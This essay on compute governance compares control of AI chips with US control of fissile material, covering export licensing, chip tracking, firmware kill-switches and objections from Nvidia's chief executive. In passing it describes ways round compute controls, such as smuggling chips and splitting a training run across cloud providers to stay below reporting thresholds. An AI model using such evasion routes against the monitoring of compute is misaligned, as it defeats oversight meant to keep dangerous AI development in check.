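# AI Chips, Fissile Material and Executive Power

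## What controlling fissile material meant, and what an AI chip is

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Training an advanced AI system requires a great many of these chips, just as building a nuclear bomb requires fissile material. Some writers on AI policy have therefore asked whether controlling the chips would give a government the same kind of control over AI that the United States had over the bomb when it owned all the fissile material in the country.

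The narrower question here is whether chips give that hold to the executive, meaning the head of government and the departments that person directs, and above all to the US president. Writers have given three answers. Some think chips resemble enriched uranium closely enough for the comparison to guide policy. Others regard chips as commercial goods that no state could hold in the same way. A third group accepts that the chokepoint exists but thinks companies and foreign suppliers control it. Judging between them takes some knowledge of how the United States controlled fissile material and of what has to happen before a chip can do AI work.

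### From ore to bomb material

Mined uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that both weapons and civilian reactors need, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021). The other 99.3 percent is uranium-238, which neither can use directly. Isotopes are variants of one element that differ slightly in weight and hardly at all in chemistry, so ordinary refining cannot separate them.

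Mills process uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which conversion plants turn into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, that still has the natural mix of isotopes. Enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235, today by feeding the gas through centrifuges that spin fast enough to separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. One centrifuge raises the share very little, so a plant links many of them in series. For the fuel in current American reactors, the plant can stop at a low level, and the Utah Office of Energy Development's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) gives 5 percent as the upper limit. For a weapon, the operator has to continue to a far higher level, which produces highly enriched uranium.

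Reactor fuel and bomb material therefore come from the same kind of plant, which is why governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons pay so much attention to enrichment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes enrichment capacity as the key determinant of "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Plutonium offers a second route. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the spent fuel. This route also needs large, conspicuous buildings.

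Spending on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program, suggests that making fissile material was harder than designing the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) found in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the money went to the plants that produced fissile material and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. Of some $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945, a single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for $512 million, nearly seven times the Los Alamos budget. Spending is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since good physicists cost less than buildings. But Wellerstein draws the same lesson from the German program, which never came near industrial production even though its scientists were not so far behind in their understanding.

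In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, tested the design problem by itself by asking a handful of young physicists to design a bomb from unclassified sources alone. According to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025), they had a "credible" design within three years. In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), on his blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein pointed out that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the fissile material, casting the explosives and assembling the device without dying. The later history of proliferation fits this view. Sastry and colleagues cite case studies of states that had access to design information and still could not build a weapon. Secrecy about designs could delay a determined government, but no government could build a bomb without the fissile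 material.

### From government ownership to licensing

A year after Hiroshima, the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which put fissile material under government control. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency whose five members were appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. It treated uranium differently before and after enrichment. Private companies could still mine uranium, but once the ore had left the ground, nobody could sell, receive or export it without a license from the Commission, except in negligible quantities. The Commission could also requisition the ore it needed if it paid compensation.

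The Act ended almost all private ownership from enrichment onward. The Commission became the exclusive owner of every plant that could produce fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It also took title to all fissile material "now or hereafter produced", and compensated anyone who owned some when the Act took effect. The Commission could let researchers, doctors and licensed users hold fissile material, provided each held less than the amount needed for a weapon.

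The 1946 Act reserved several decisions for the president. At least once a year, the president had to set the amount of fissile material that the Commission's plants would produce. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed every year. The president could order the Commission to deliver material or finished weapons to the armed forces, and made the final decision when the military objected to something the Commission had done. The commissioners ran the system day to day, and the Act listed inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds on which the president could remove one of them. So even when the president's control over the material was at its height, the president exercised it partly through an agency with some independence.

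The first of two further limits is that the Act covered who made and held the weapons, but not who could fire them. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in an online archive on presidential nuclear authority, notes that people often cite the Act as the legal basis for the president's power to launch nuclear weapons, although its text contains nothing about their use. Under Truman, the Commission kept custody of nearly the whole stockpile. From Eisenhower onward, the military had custody of nearly every weapon but still could not use one without presidential authority, so possessing the weapons was separate from having authority over their use.

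The other limit was territorial, because Congress could give the government ownership only of material under American jurisdiction. The Soviet Union built its own reactors and plants and tested a bomb in 1949. Government ownership gave the president complete control over who inside the United States could obtain fissile material, but abroad it gave him only the ability to withhold American supplies.

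The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* soon narrowed federal ownership by allowing private companies to own reactors, and in principle production plants, under license. The fuel remained federal property. A power company could run its own reactor for profit on government uranium, on condition that the uranium not be used to make a weapon. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licenses, enter a plant, and take the material back or operate the plant itself, paying for the damage. The section made no provision for a declaration by the president.

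Ten years later the government gave up title as well. In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964). "Special nuclear material" was the law's newer name for enriched uranium and plutonium. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called compulsory federal ownership no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry and said the government would keep the control it needed. The act's closing provisions do preserve all existing authority to regulate the material and the plants, and to attach safeguards to exports. Under the US Code as govinfo publishes it, after 1970 the Commission could generally supply operators of licensed power reactors only by sale, and no longer by lease.

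This second arrangement is probably the more useful one to compare with chips. Companies own nearly all AI chips, as they have owned reactor fuel since the 1960s. The government kept control of the fuel after the move to private ownership because nobody could lawfully hold it without a license. It helped that the government had started out owning all of it and knowing where it was.

### From a chip design to a data center

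An AI chip has a longer production chain than enriched uranium, and the chain starts with information. Engineers at a design company work out how to arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, and record the design in a set of files. Many design companies own no factory, so they send the files to a firm that manufactures chips for others.

The factory depends on lithography machines, which use light to print a circuit pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength, so the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. The factory repeats this printing many times, etching away material or adding new material in between, until the circuit is dozens of layers high. Fabrication takes months and produces wafers that each hold many copies of the processor.

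AI work moves enormous tables of numbers in and out of memory, and a processor on its own would spend most of its time waiting for data. Makers of AI chips therefore put high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. This memory consists of stacked chips with a very wide connection to the circuits that do the calculating. Advanced packaging, which has become a specialized industry, joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base. Server makers then mount the packaged chips, often eight to a machine, together with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling. A data center houses thousands of these servers, with enough electricity to run them and a network fast enough for them to work on one problem.

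A small number of firms dominate several of these stages; Sastry and colleagues single out design, extreme ultraviolet lithography and fabrication. The stage at which a government intervenes determines what the intervention affects and how soon. Blocking the sale of a lithography machine reduces the supply of new chips some years later, but leaves every existing chip running. Blocking the sale of finished chips affects the buyer within months. An order to a data center takes effect the same day, but only where the government has authority over the data center.

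### Training, inference and two units of measurement

AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. It is the most demanding part of development and often takes thousands of chips, usually in one place because they have to exchange results constantly. Inference is running the finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question. A single copy needs far less computing power than training did and may fit on a few chips. A company with hundreds of millions of users runs many copies, so it may need a very large amount of computing power for inference in total, but it can divide the work among many sites.

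Chip controls that keep someone from assembling a large cluster make it hard for them to train a leading model, but do much less to stop them from running a model whose weights they already have.

Officials who want to regulate chips need a way to say which chips they mean. American export rules require a license above certain levels of performance, and the main measure is total processing performance (TPP): the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that came out in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

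990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives the same result for both. The multiplication keeps a chip from looking more powerful merely because its maker quotes its speed on shorter, less precise numbers.

TPP describes a single chip. To compare stocks of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined rated speed. Ten thousand chips with half the H100's speed count as 5,000 H100-equivalents. Both units leave out how quickly a chip can access its memory and how well it exchanges data with neighboring chips, so two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents may perform quite differently, especially at inference.

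### Chokepoints, leverage and four things to do with them

A chokepoint is a stage that everyone must pass through, that has no ready substitute, and that its controller can close. Leverage is the broader ability to change what others do by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold something they need. A supplier can have leverage without a chokepoint if the alternatives are worse or slower to arrive, but that leverage shrinks as the alternatives improve. Enrichment and plutonium production together were a chokepoint for anyone in the United States who wanted a bomb, while the Soviet Union had to build that stage for itself.

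An executive could use a chokepoint in AI chips to deny chips to foreigners, allocate them at home, monitor what their owners do with them, or shut them off. Sastry and colleagues use three similar categories (visibility, allocation and enforcement), but exports are listed separately here because American law treats a sale abroad very differently from a sale at home. Whether chips give the executive a chokepoint depends on which of the four uses is meant, so the later sections specify which. The distinction mattered less for fissile material because the 1946 Act provided for all four.

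Denial was the simplest control. The Act banned exports of fissile material and forbade the Commission to distribute any to a foreign government. The equivalent for chips is the export license. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that the license requirement covers chips that contain American components and chips made abroad with American tools or software.

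Allocation meant deciding who within the United States received how much fissile material. The president set the yearly output, and the Commission chose among applicants. When requests exceeded supply, the 1954 Act directed the Commission to prefer those most likely to advance basic research, peaceful uses or the country's economic and military strength. With chips, allocation could mean subsidizing access for universities, putting government orders ahead of private ones, or pooling hardware in a joint national project.

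The Commission kept watch by requiring reports and carrying out frequent inspections. For chips, Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register and a requirement that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, report large training runs. CNAS describes a way to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. This check could confirm that a chip is not in China without revealing what it is computing.

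Shutting off is the most drastic of the four. The Commission had to recall material from users who broke its rules, and the emergency clause of the 1954 Act let it take back everything it had distributed. A chip might be built to allow something similar. In one design that CNAS outlines, the chip needs a license that it uses up as it calculates, and it slows down or stops when the license runs out. Some manufacturers already sold chips with features they could deactivate remotely, but as of December 2024 no widely deployed technology could prevent an unauthorized owner from using an AI chip after export. Inside the United States, the executive would not need such technology if it had the legal authority to order data center operators to turn the machines off.

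## The case that AI chips are like enriched uranium

Most people who compare chips with uranium want governments to regulate AI, and have looked for a part of AI that a government can physically control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them give chips the role that fissile material has in nuclear policy. Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace", whose title echoes President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have participating states regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay out.

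Critics often reply that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for policy on one to borrow from the other. Hatz answers that people can still use the comparison to find concepts, warn against policies that failed, or get ambitious proposals taken seriously. That defense doesn't help much here, because to show that a president can control AI through chips, the comparison needs chips to resemble uranium in the ways that gave the government its power over the bomb.

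### Why compute rather than algorithms or data

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case. Developing AI takes algorithms, data, compute and skilled people, and they argue that compute is the input governments can regulate most effectively. They need to show that compute matters a great deal to AI and that a government can control it.

To show that computing power is important, they cite the growth in how much of it AI developers use. Between 2010 and 2023, the computing power behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 350 million. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers must have covered much of the growth by spending more on chips. They had a reason to spend more, because according to what researchers call scaling laws, a model's errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers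 use more computing power, more data and larger models. If larger training runs ever stopped improving models, control over chips would matter much less.

The claim that governments can control compute rests on four properties. Sastry and colleagues rate each input on all four, and rate the finished model as well:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
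| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need a large building and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and the data center around it needs permits and a grid connection. By one estimate, only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An algorithm, by contrast, is a file, and nobody outside a company can see whether its engineers are using it. Sastry and colleagues admit that satellite photographs don't show what the computers inside a building are doing, and that a determined owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site.

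AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. People without a chip must rent time on one from a cloud company. A chip can also do only so many calculations a second, so one user's work displaces another's. Published algorithms and data have neither property. Once people have downloaded a paper or a dataset, deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

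Officials can also measure compute by counting chips and comparing their speed, memory and connections, so they can set license thresholds using metrics such as TPP. Talent is much harder to measure. A government could count a researcher's citations, but these vary by field and favor older scientists. In a free society, it also has limited power over where researchers work and what they think about.

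The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020, Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for manufacturing the most advanced chips. It depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs. New competitors can't enter quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Data, by contrast, can come from almost anywhere. The controls could also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data center chips for AI were roughly one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.

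These ratings are the researchers' comparative judgments. They make a good case that a government should try to control chips before algorithms. But algorithms are hard to control, so the ratings don't show that chips can be controlled nearly as well as fissile material has been.

### The uranium analogy, step by step

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with that of AI models. Uranium ore is processed into yellowcake and then into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training runs on those chips produce models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor, and the output of each can serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Engineers can grade uranium numerically by its enrichment level, and chips by measures such as operations per watt.

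They then correct the analogy in a footnote. An enrichment plant processes uranium and a chip processes data, so a single AI chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, and a data center corresponds to an enrichment plant.

The correction matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. If chips are centrifuges, then the counterpart of highly enriched uranium is the trained model, which rates low on two of the four properties. A government that controls centrifuges can limit how much uranium a country enriches from then on, but this does not recover the uranium already enriched. Nuclear inspectors monitor centrifuges closely, but they also monitor the uranium. Centrifuges are also reusable, and the same machine can serve a power program one year and a weapons program the next. Similarly, a chip whose buyer promised to use it for weather forecasts can later be put to another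 use. Calling chips the uranium of AI therefore overstates the analogy.

Sastry and colleagues mainly want to borrow the accounting system used for nuclear material. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, record who produces the material, where it goes and what becomes of it. They support these records with serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections. A similar system could track advanced chips from the factory to the data center.

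They think chips would be easier to control than uranium in one respect, because some stages of chip production have only one manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of governments that coordinate their nuclear exports, controls a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Each good on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The comparison is fair but limited, because it covers equipment and materials that a weapons program might buy, not fissile material itself, which the government alone owned in the United States after 1946. A stage with a single private maker is also easy to regulate only for the government that has authority over that maker.

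Sastry and colleagues concede several other limits to the comparison. Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow set of uses that an inspector can infer, while a capable model has far more. Nuclear controls developed over decades of crises and hard political fights, which left a patchwork of rules. Chips give off no radiation, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors they use for uranium.

Their most damaging concession is that nuclear history has no real parallel to the release of a trained model's weights. A state that obtains bomb designs still has to make the fissile material, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights gets the product of the training run without needing the chips used to train it. The papers that followed *Computing Power* offer no solution to this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists much the same parallels and the same two problems,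 that chips are undetectable at borders and that weights can be copied. It adds that a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies, as people split bank transactions to stay below a reporting threshold.

Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear record encouraging because few states have acquired nuclear weapons and no terrorist has used one. They give the control system some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much it deserves, since fissile material would have been difficult to make even without inspectors.

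### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would do

An AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and a founder of the data company Scale AI have proposed a policy based on the comparison. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say the goal of what they call compute security is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that compute determines what an AI system can do much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield, and cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests.

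Their plan starts with records. Anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a license through an agency such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department. The application would identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or relocation. More enforcement officers would visit data centers to check their chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed broken or obsolete chips, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

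New firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip, could check the chip's location and require periodic authorization for it to keep running. It could also block connections to any chip not on an approved list, which would keep smugglers from assembling a large cluster, and let a chip run finished models but not train new ones without authorization. Hendrycks and colleagues expect firmware to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work, though they do not expect it to be perfectly secure.

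They are more confident about finding data centers, and say satellite images would easily reveal undeclared ones. That seems too optimistic. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that there could be hidden sites, and a government trying to hide one could put it next to an aluminum smelter or another plant that already uses a lot of power.

This proposal is closer to the licensing of reactor fuel after 1964 than to the government ownership of 1946. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from a narrow set of "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They hope that China will come to guard its own chips for the same reason that the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Soviet collapse.

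They reject a proposed new Manhattan Project in which the president would gather AI chips into a single desert compound. The plan would rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. They think a rival would see the compound by satellite and sabotage or attack it before the project succeeded. On this account, the physical bulk that lets a government find a data center also lets its enemies find it, so chips could give foreign governments leverage over the president as well.

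### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes applying the international part of the nuclear system to AI chips. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield, who also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would apply the same rule to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. A new International AI Agency would set the safeguards and check that countries followed them. A country that failed to comply could not import the chips until it did.

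He would build this up in four phases. First, governments would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Second, they would make the last recorded holder of a missing chip legally responsible for it, and test the registry with random audits. Third, they would require security features on the chips. In the last phase, members would start withholding chips from countries outside the system, to stop any of them from becoming a "compute haven", the AI version of a tax haven.

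Similarly, a domestic company that refused to submit its largest training runs to oversight would lose permission to accumulate the chips it needed for them. Belfield refers throughout to what "governments" would allow, and leaves open whether a minister, a regulator or a legislature would decide.

One of his arguments is that chips give a supplier more lasting leverage than uranium does. Highly enriched uranium keeps more or less forever, so a state that has acquired enough for a bomb no longer needs its supplier. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying them, and the supplier can renew its threat with every generation. This leverage is real, but it works only on people who need to be at the frontier, because old chips keep working and can still run an old model.

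Belfield also warns that controls give buyers a motive to smuggle, to develop methods that need less compute and to build their own supply chains. In 2024, though, he considered smuggling small and Chinese self-sufficiency years away. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a division between states that are allowed the chips and states that are not, as many states resent the NPT. China might see the agreement as one more hostile act. The scheme also assumes that each generation of the best models will need more compute than the one before. If scaling failed, or if developers learned to train large models across scattered sites, he thinks there would be much less reason to adopt it.

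### From regulation to executive leverage

So far the argument concerns what states can do, and in the case of Sastry and colleagues it is broader even than that. They use "policymaker" for anyone with the authority to change rules or behavior, including lawmakers, standard-setting bodies, coalitions of governments and managers of AI companies. It does not follow from the fact that some policymaker could regulate chips that a president could do so alone. Written out, the argument for presidential control would go like this:

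1. Developing and widely deploying advanced AI takes large numbers of AI chips.
2. Because chips have the four properties, states can regulate who gets them and how they use them.
3. Therefore the president has leverage over everyone who develops or deploys advanced AI.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs at least four more:

- **No substitutes.** Developers cannot do nearly as well with chips outside American control, or with far fewer chips.
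- **A gate that holds.** When the government refuses a license or gives an order, the chips really do stay out of reach.
- **Legal authority.** The law lets the president act without first going back to Congress.
- **Executive control.** The president's officials decide what happens to the chips, and the owners and suppliers of the chips do not.

How much each premise matters depends on what the president is trying to do. Denying chips to foreigners depends mostly on the gate and on whether foreigners can get substitutes. Allocating chips at home, or shutting them off, depends more on the law and the chips' owners, since a company ordered to shut down its data center in Virginia can't quickly replace it with Chinese chips.

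A country's total stock of chips may be the wrong measure of its ability to find substitutes. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. He nonetheless thought that China could pool enough chips to match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had around 100,000. He expected that by 2030 a leading model might take millions of chips, and pooling would no longer work. If he is right, denying chips to a rival slows it down for as long as scaling continues. That provides leverage, but it is a weaker barrier than the one faced by a state that wanted a bomb and had no fissile material.

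Export controls on advanced chips began in October 2022 and are still expanding. In November 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Derek B. Johnson, 2026) reported a rule that requires licenses for five more countries and restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes. The executive can evidently change the controls, but if it is still extending them after four years, it probably thinks that restricted buyers have been getting chips, or the use of them, anyway.

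The government can use legal authority to pressure AI companies without controlling their chips. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told an interviewer in October 2026 that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to pull back a model after the government learned that someone had broken its safeguards, and came under export controls within two hours. If that is accurate, the executive can put pressure on a leading developer very quickly. But the dispute was over a model, and by Michael's account nobody had to find, seize or switch off a chip. The episode is good evidence that the executive has power over AI, but not that this power comes from chips.

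The least obvious premise of the uranium comparison is that the executive controls the chips. The power to exclude others from using a chip belongs first to whoever has it, because they can shut it off. Under the 1946 Act, the same body owned and regulated fissile material, but a president who wants to exclude someone from a company's chips has to make the company do it. Further up the supply chain, Belfield lists the United States as one of five places whose cooperation his agreement would need, along with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

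Chips could even make presidential control harder. Sastry and colleagues describe hardware that would begin a large training run only after several parties, perhaps a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, had approved it with cryptographic signatures. They compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that take more than one authorized person to open. They raise the idea partly because they worry about any one authority gaining too much power over compute, and they also want legal safeguards on whatever controls governments adopt. Under such a system, a president might be able to block a training run but could not start one without the other signatures.

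## The case that AI chips are commercial goods and cannot be held like uranium

The best-known opponent of the uranium comparison is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that AI is like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which the United States doesn't want to send abroad. Huang called it a lousy analogy. He said Nvidia makes "a chip that they can make themselves", where "they" means the Chinese. He added that if a chip counts as a weapon because it can run a dangerous program, then so do microprocessors, memory chips and electricity.

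In a talk at Stanford, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, answered Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, Huang replied that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own children, but wouldn't recommend an atomic bomb to anybody. He has also said that "no one needs atomic bombs, everyone needs AI", as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO on sovereign AI for countries*.

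Huang's arguments need checking because Nvidia may lose a sale whenever a government holds back a chip. His Stanford argument isn't very good. It works against Amodei, who was talking about finished weapons, but not against Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare chips with enriched uranium. People don't recommend reactor fuel to their children either, yet power companies routinely buy it. To defeat the comparison, Huang's side needs a difference between chips and reactor fuel that changes what a government can do. One such difference is the point at which the many uses arise.

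### Inspecting reactors and inspecting computers

Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, making bombs and running reactors. The electricity from those reactors has many uses, but nobody can turn it back into bomb material. Inspectors can therefore watch a few hundred reactors and the plants that supply them, and ignore how people use the electricity.

With chips, the countless uses begin one step earlier, because the same processor can run a cancer study or search for flaws in a bank's software. The two jobs look alike from outside the building. Telling them apart requires inspecting the computing itself, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to identify the dangerous jobs while keeping the others private.

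Even Barnett (2026), a firm supporter of control, concedes much of this in *The Closing Window*. He wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, and hopes for monitoring that can distinguish training from inference without being too intrusive. If governments can't trust such methods, he writes, they might have to demand to see every job a chip runs, or have owners switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. A government could perhaps ask that of a few AI laboratories, but most of the chips are probably being used for other work.

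Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The figures are tentative, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, doesn't fully break down the rest. It suggests that likely users include smaller developers of language models, people running models that anyone can download, and systems for biology, robotics and image generation. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, also use a great deal, including about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Huang's list of uses for GPUs includes work that needs no AI, such as simulating molecules and processing seismic data to search for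 oil and gas.

This argument is weak against export denial, because BIS can refuse a license without inspecting anyone's computer in the United States. It is much stronger against monitoring, allocating or shutting off chips within the country, because the executive would then be interfering with ordinary business and private data on a very large scale.

Some opponents of strict control also object on political grounds. If the economy depended on large computations, an office that decided who could run them would be extraordinarily powerful, and a leader who wanted to stay in power permanently could abuse it. That may be an excellent reason not to create the office, but it can't support the claim that chips give the executive no leverage, because the objection is that controlling them would give it too much.

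### What restriction costs

When Congress took over fissile material in 1946, there was no civilian nuclear industry to disrupt. Nobody had built a nuclear power station, and the government was the main customer for its own plants' output. AI chips are already part of a large private economy. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output and equal to about 3 percent of America's. A president who took over those chips or froze their use would stop or disrupt investment on that scale and the services that run on the chips.

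Restricting exports costs less, but Huang told Patel that the United States was conceding the world's second-largest computing market. He worries most about software. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they have to write for Chinese chips, the models they give away will run best on those chips, and buyers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia may then choose Chinese chips too.

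Patel doubted that customers would be so loyal. Apple and Tesla sold excellent phones and cars in China, and Chinese rivals still emerged. Anthropic already runs its models on three makes of chip. Huang answered that customers switch computing platforms less readily than cars, and pointed to how long the x86 and Arm processor families have lasted. He conceded that a developer can, with a lot of work, move a model to other hardware. So the cost he describes is plausible, but neither man estimated its size.

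If Huang is right about stickiness, selling chips freely would make foreign developers dependent on American hardware, and a president could use that dependence as leverage by threatening to cut them off. But carrying out the threat would push those developers to rebuild on someone else's chips, which would weaken the next threat. A supplier of highly enriched uranium faces a milder form of this problem, since a customer who is cut off can't switch to another supplier's product by rewriting software.

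Huang doesn't treat chips as ordinary merchandise, because he would give American buyers priority. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) said that the world's AI should run on American technology, but also that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. According to Fortune (2026), he accepts that national security should come first, and asks officials to specify the risk before they design an export control.

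Senator Bernie Moreno told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia's chips can be weaponized to kill Americans (Gioino, 2026, *‘You don’t make Uncrustables’*). He is surely right, but the same is true of trucks and fertilizer, and the danger doesn't show that a government can control chips as it controls uranium.

Patel's better reply was that his case didn't depend on a threshold of compute, because any additional compute helps a rival train a better model and run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang asked him to admit in return that any additional sale helps the American technology industry. On those terms, they disagree about how much added risk the benefit to the industry is worth. Patel's argument also suggests that people who say chips can't be held like uranium may be setting too high a standard for chip controls. Nuclear controls have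 to stop nearly everything because one leak of fissile material could mean one bomb. A chip ban that lets a tenth of the chips through works more like a heavy tax, and still leaves the buyer with far fewer than it wanted.

### How large a diversion would have to be

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. It allows for losses during manufacture, so it isn't the minimum a weapon needs. The U.S. Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary, and its figure for plutonium is 4 kilograms, while the IAEA's is 8.

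About 28 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by IPFM, a group of independent nuclear experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 metric tons of unused highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025.

For chips, Barnett says that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Counting each of Barnett's GPUs as one H100 gives the following shares:

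| Useful quantity | Stock | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 28 kg of highly enriched uranium | 1,240 metric tons worldwide | 0.002% |
| 10,000 H100s | 20 million H100-equivalents | 0.05% |
| 100,000 H100s | 20 million H100-equivalents | 0.5% |

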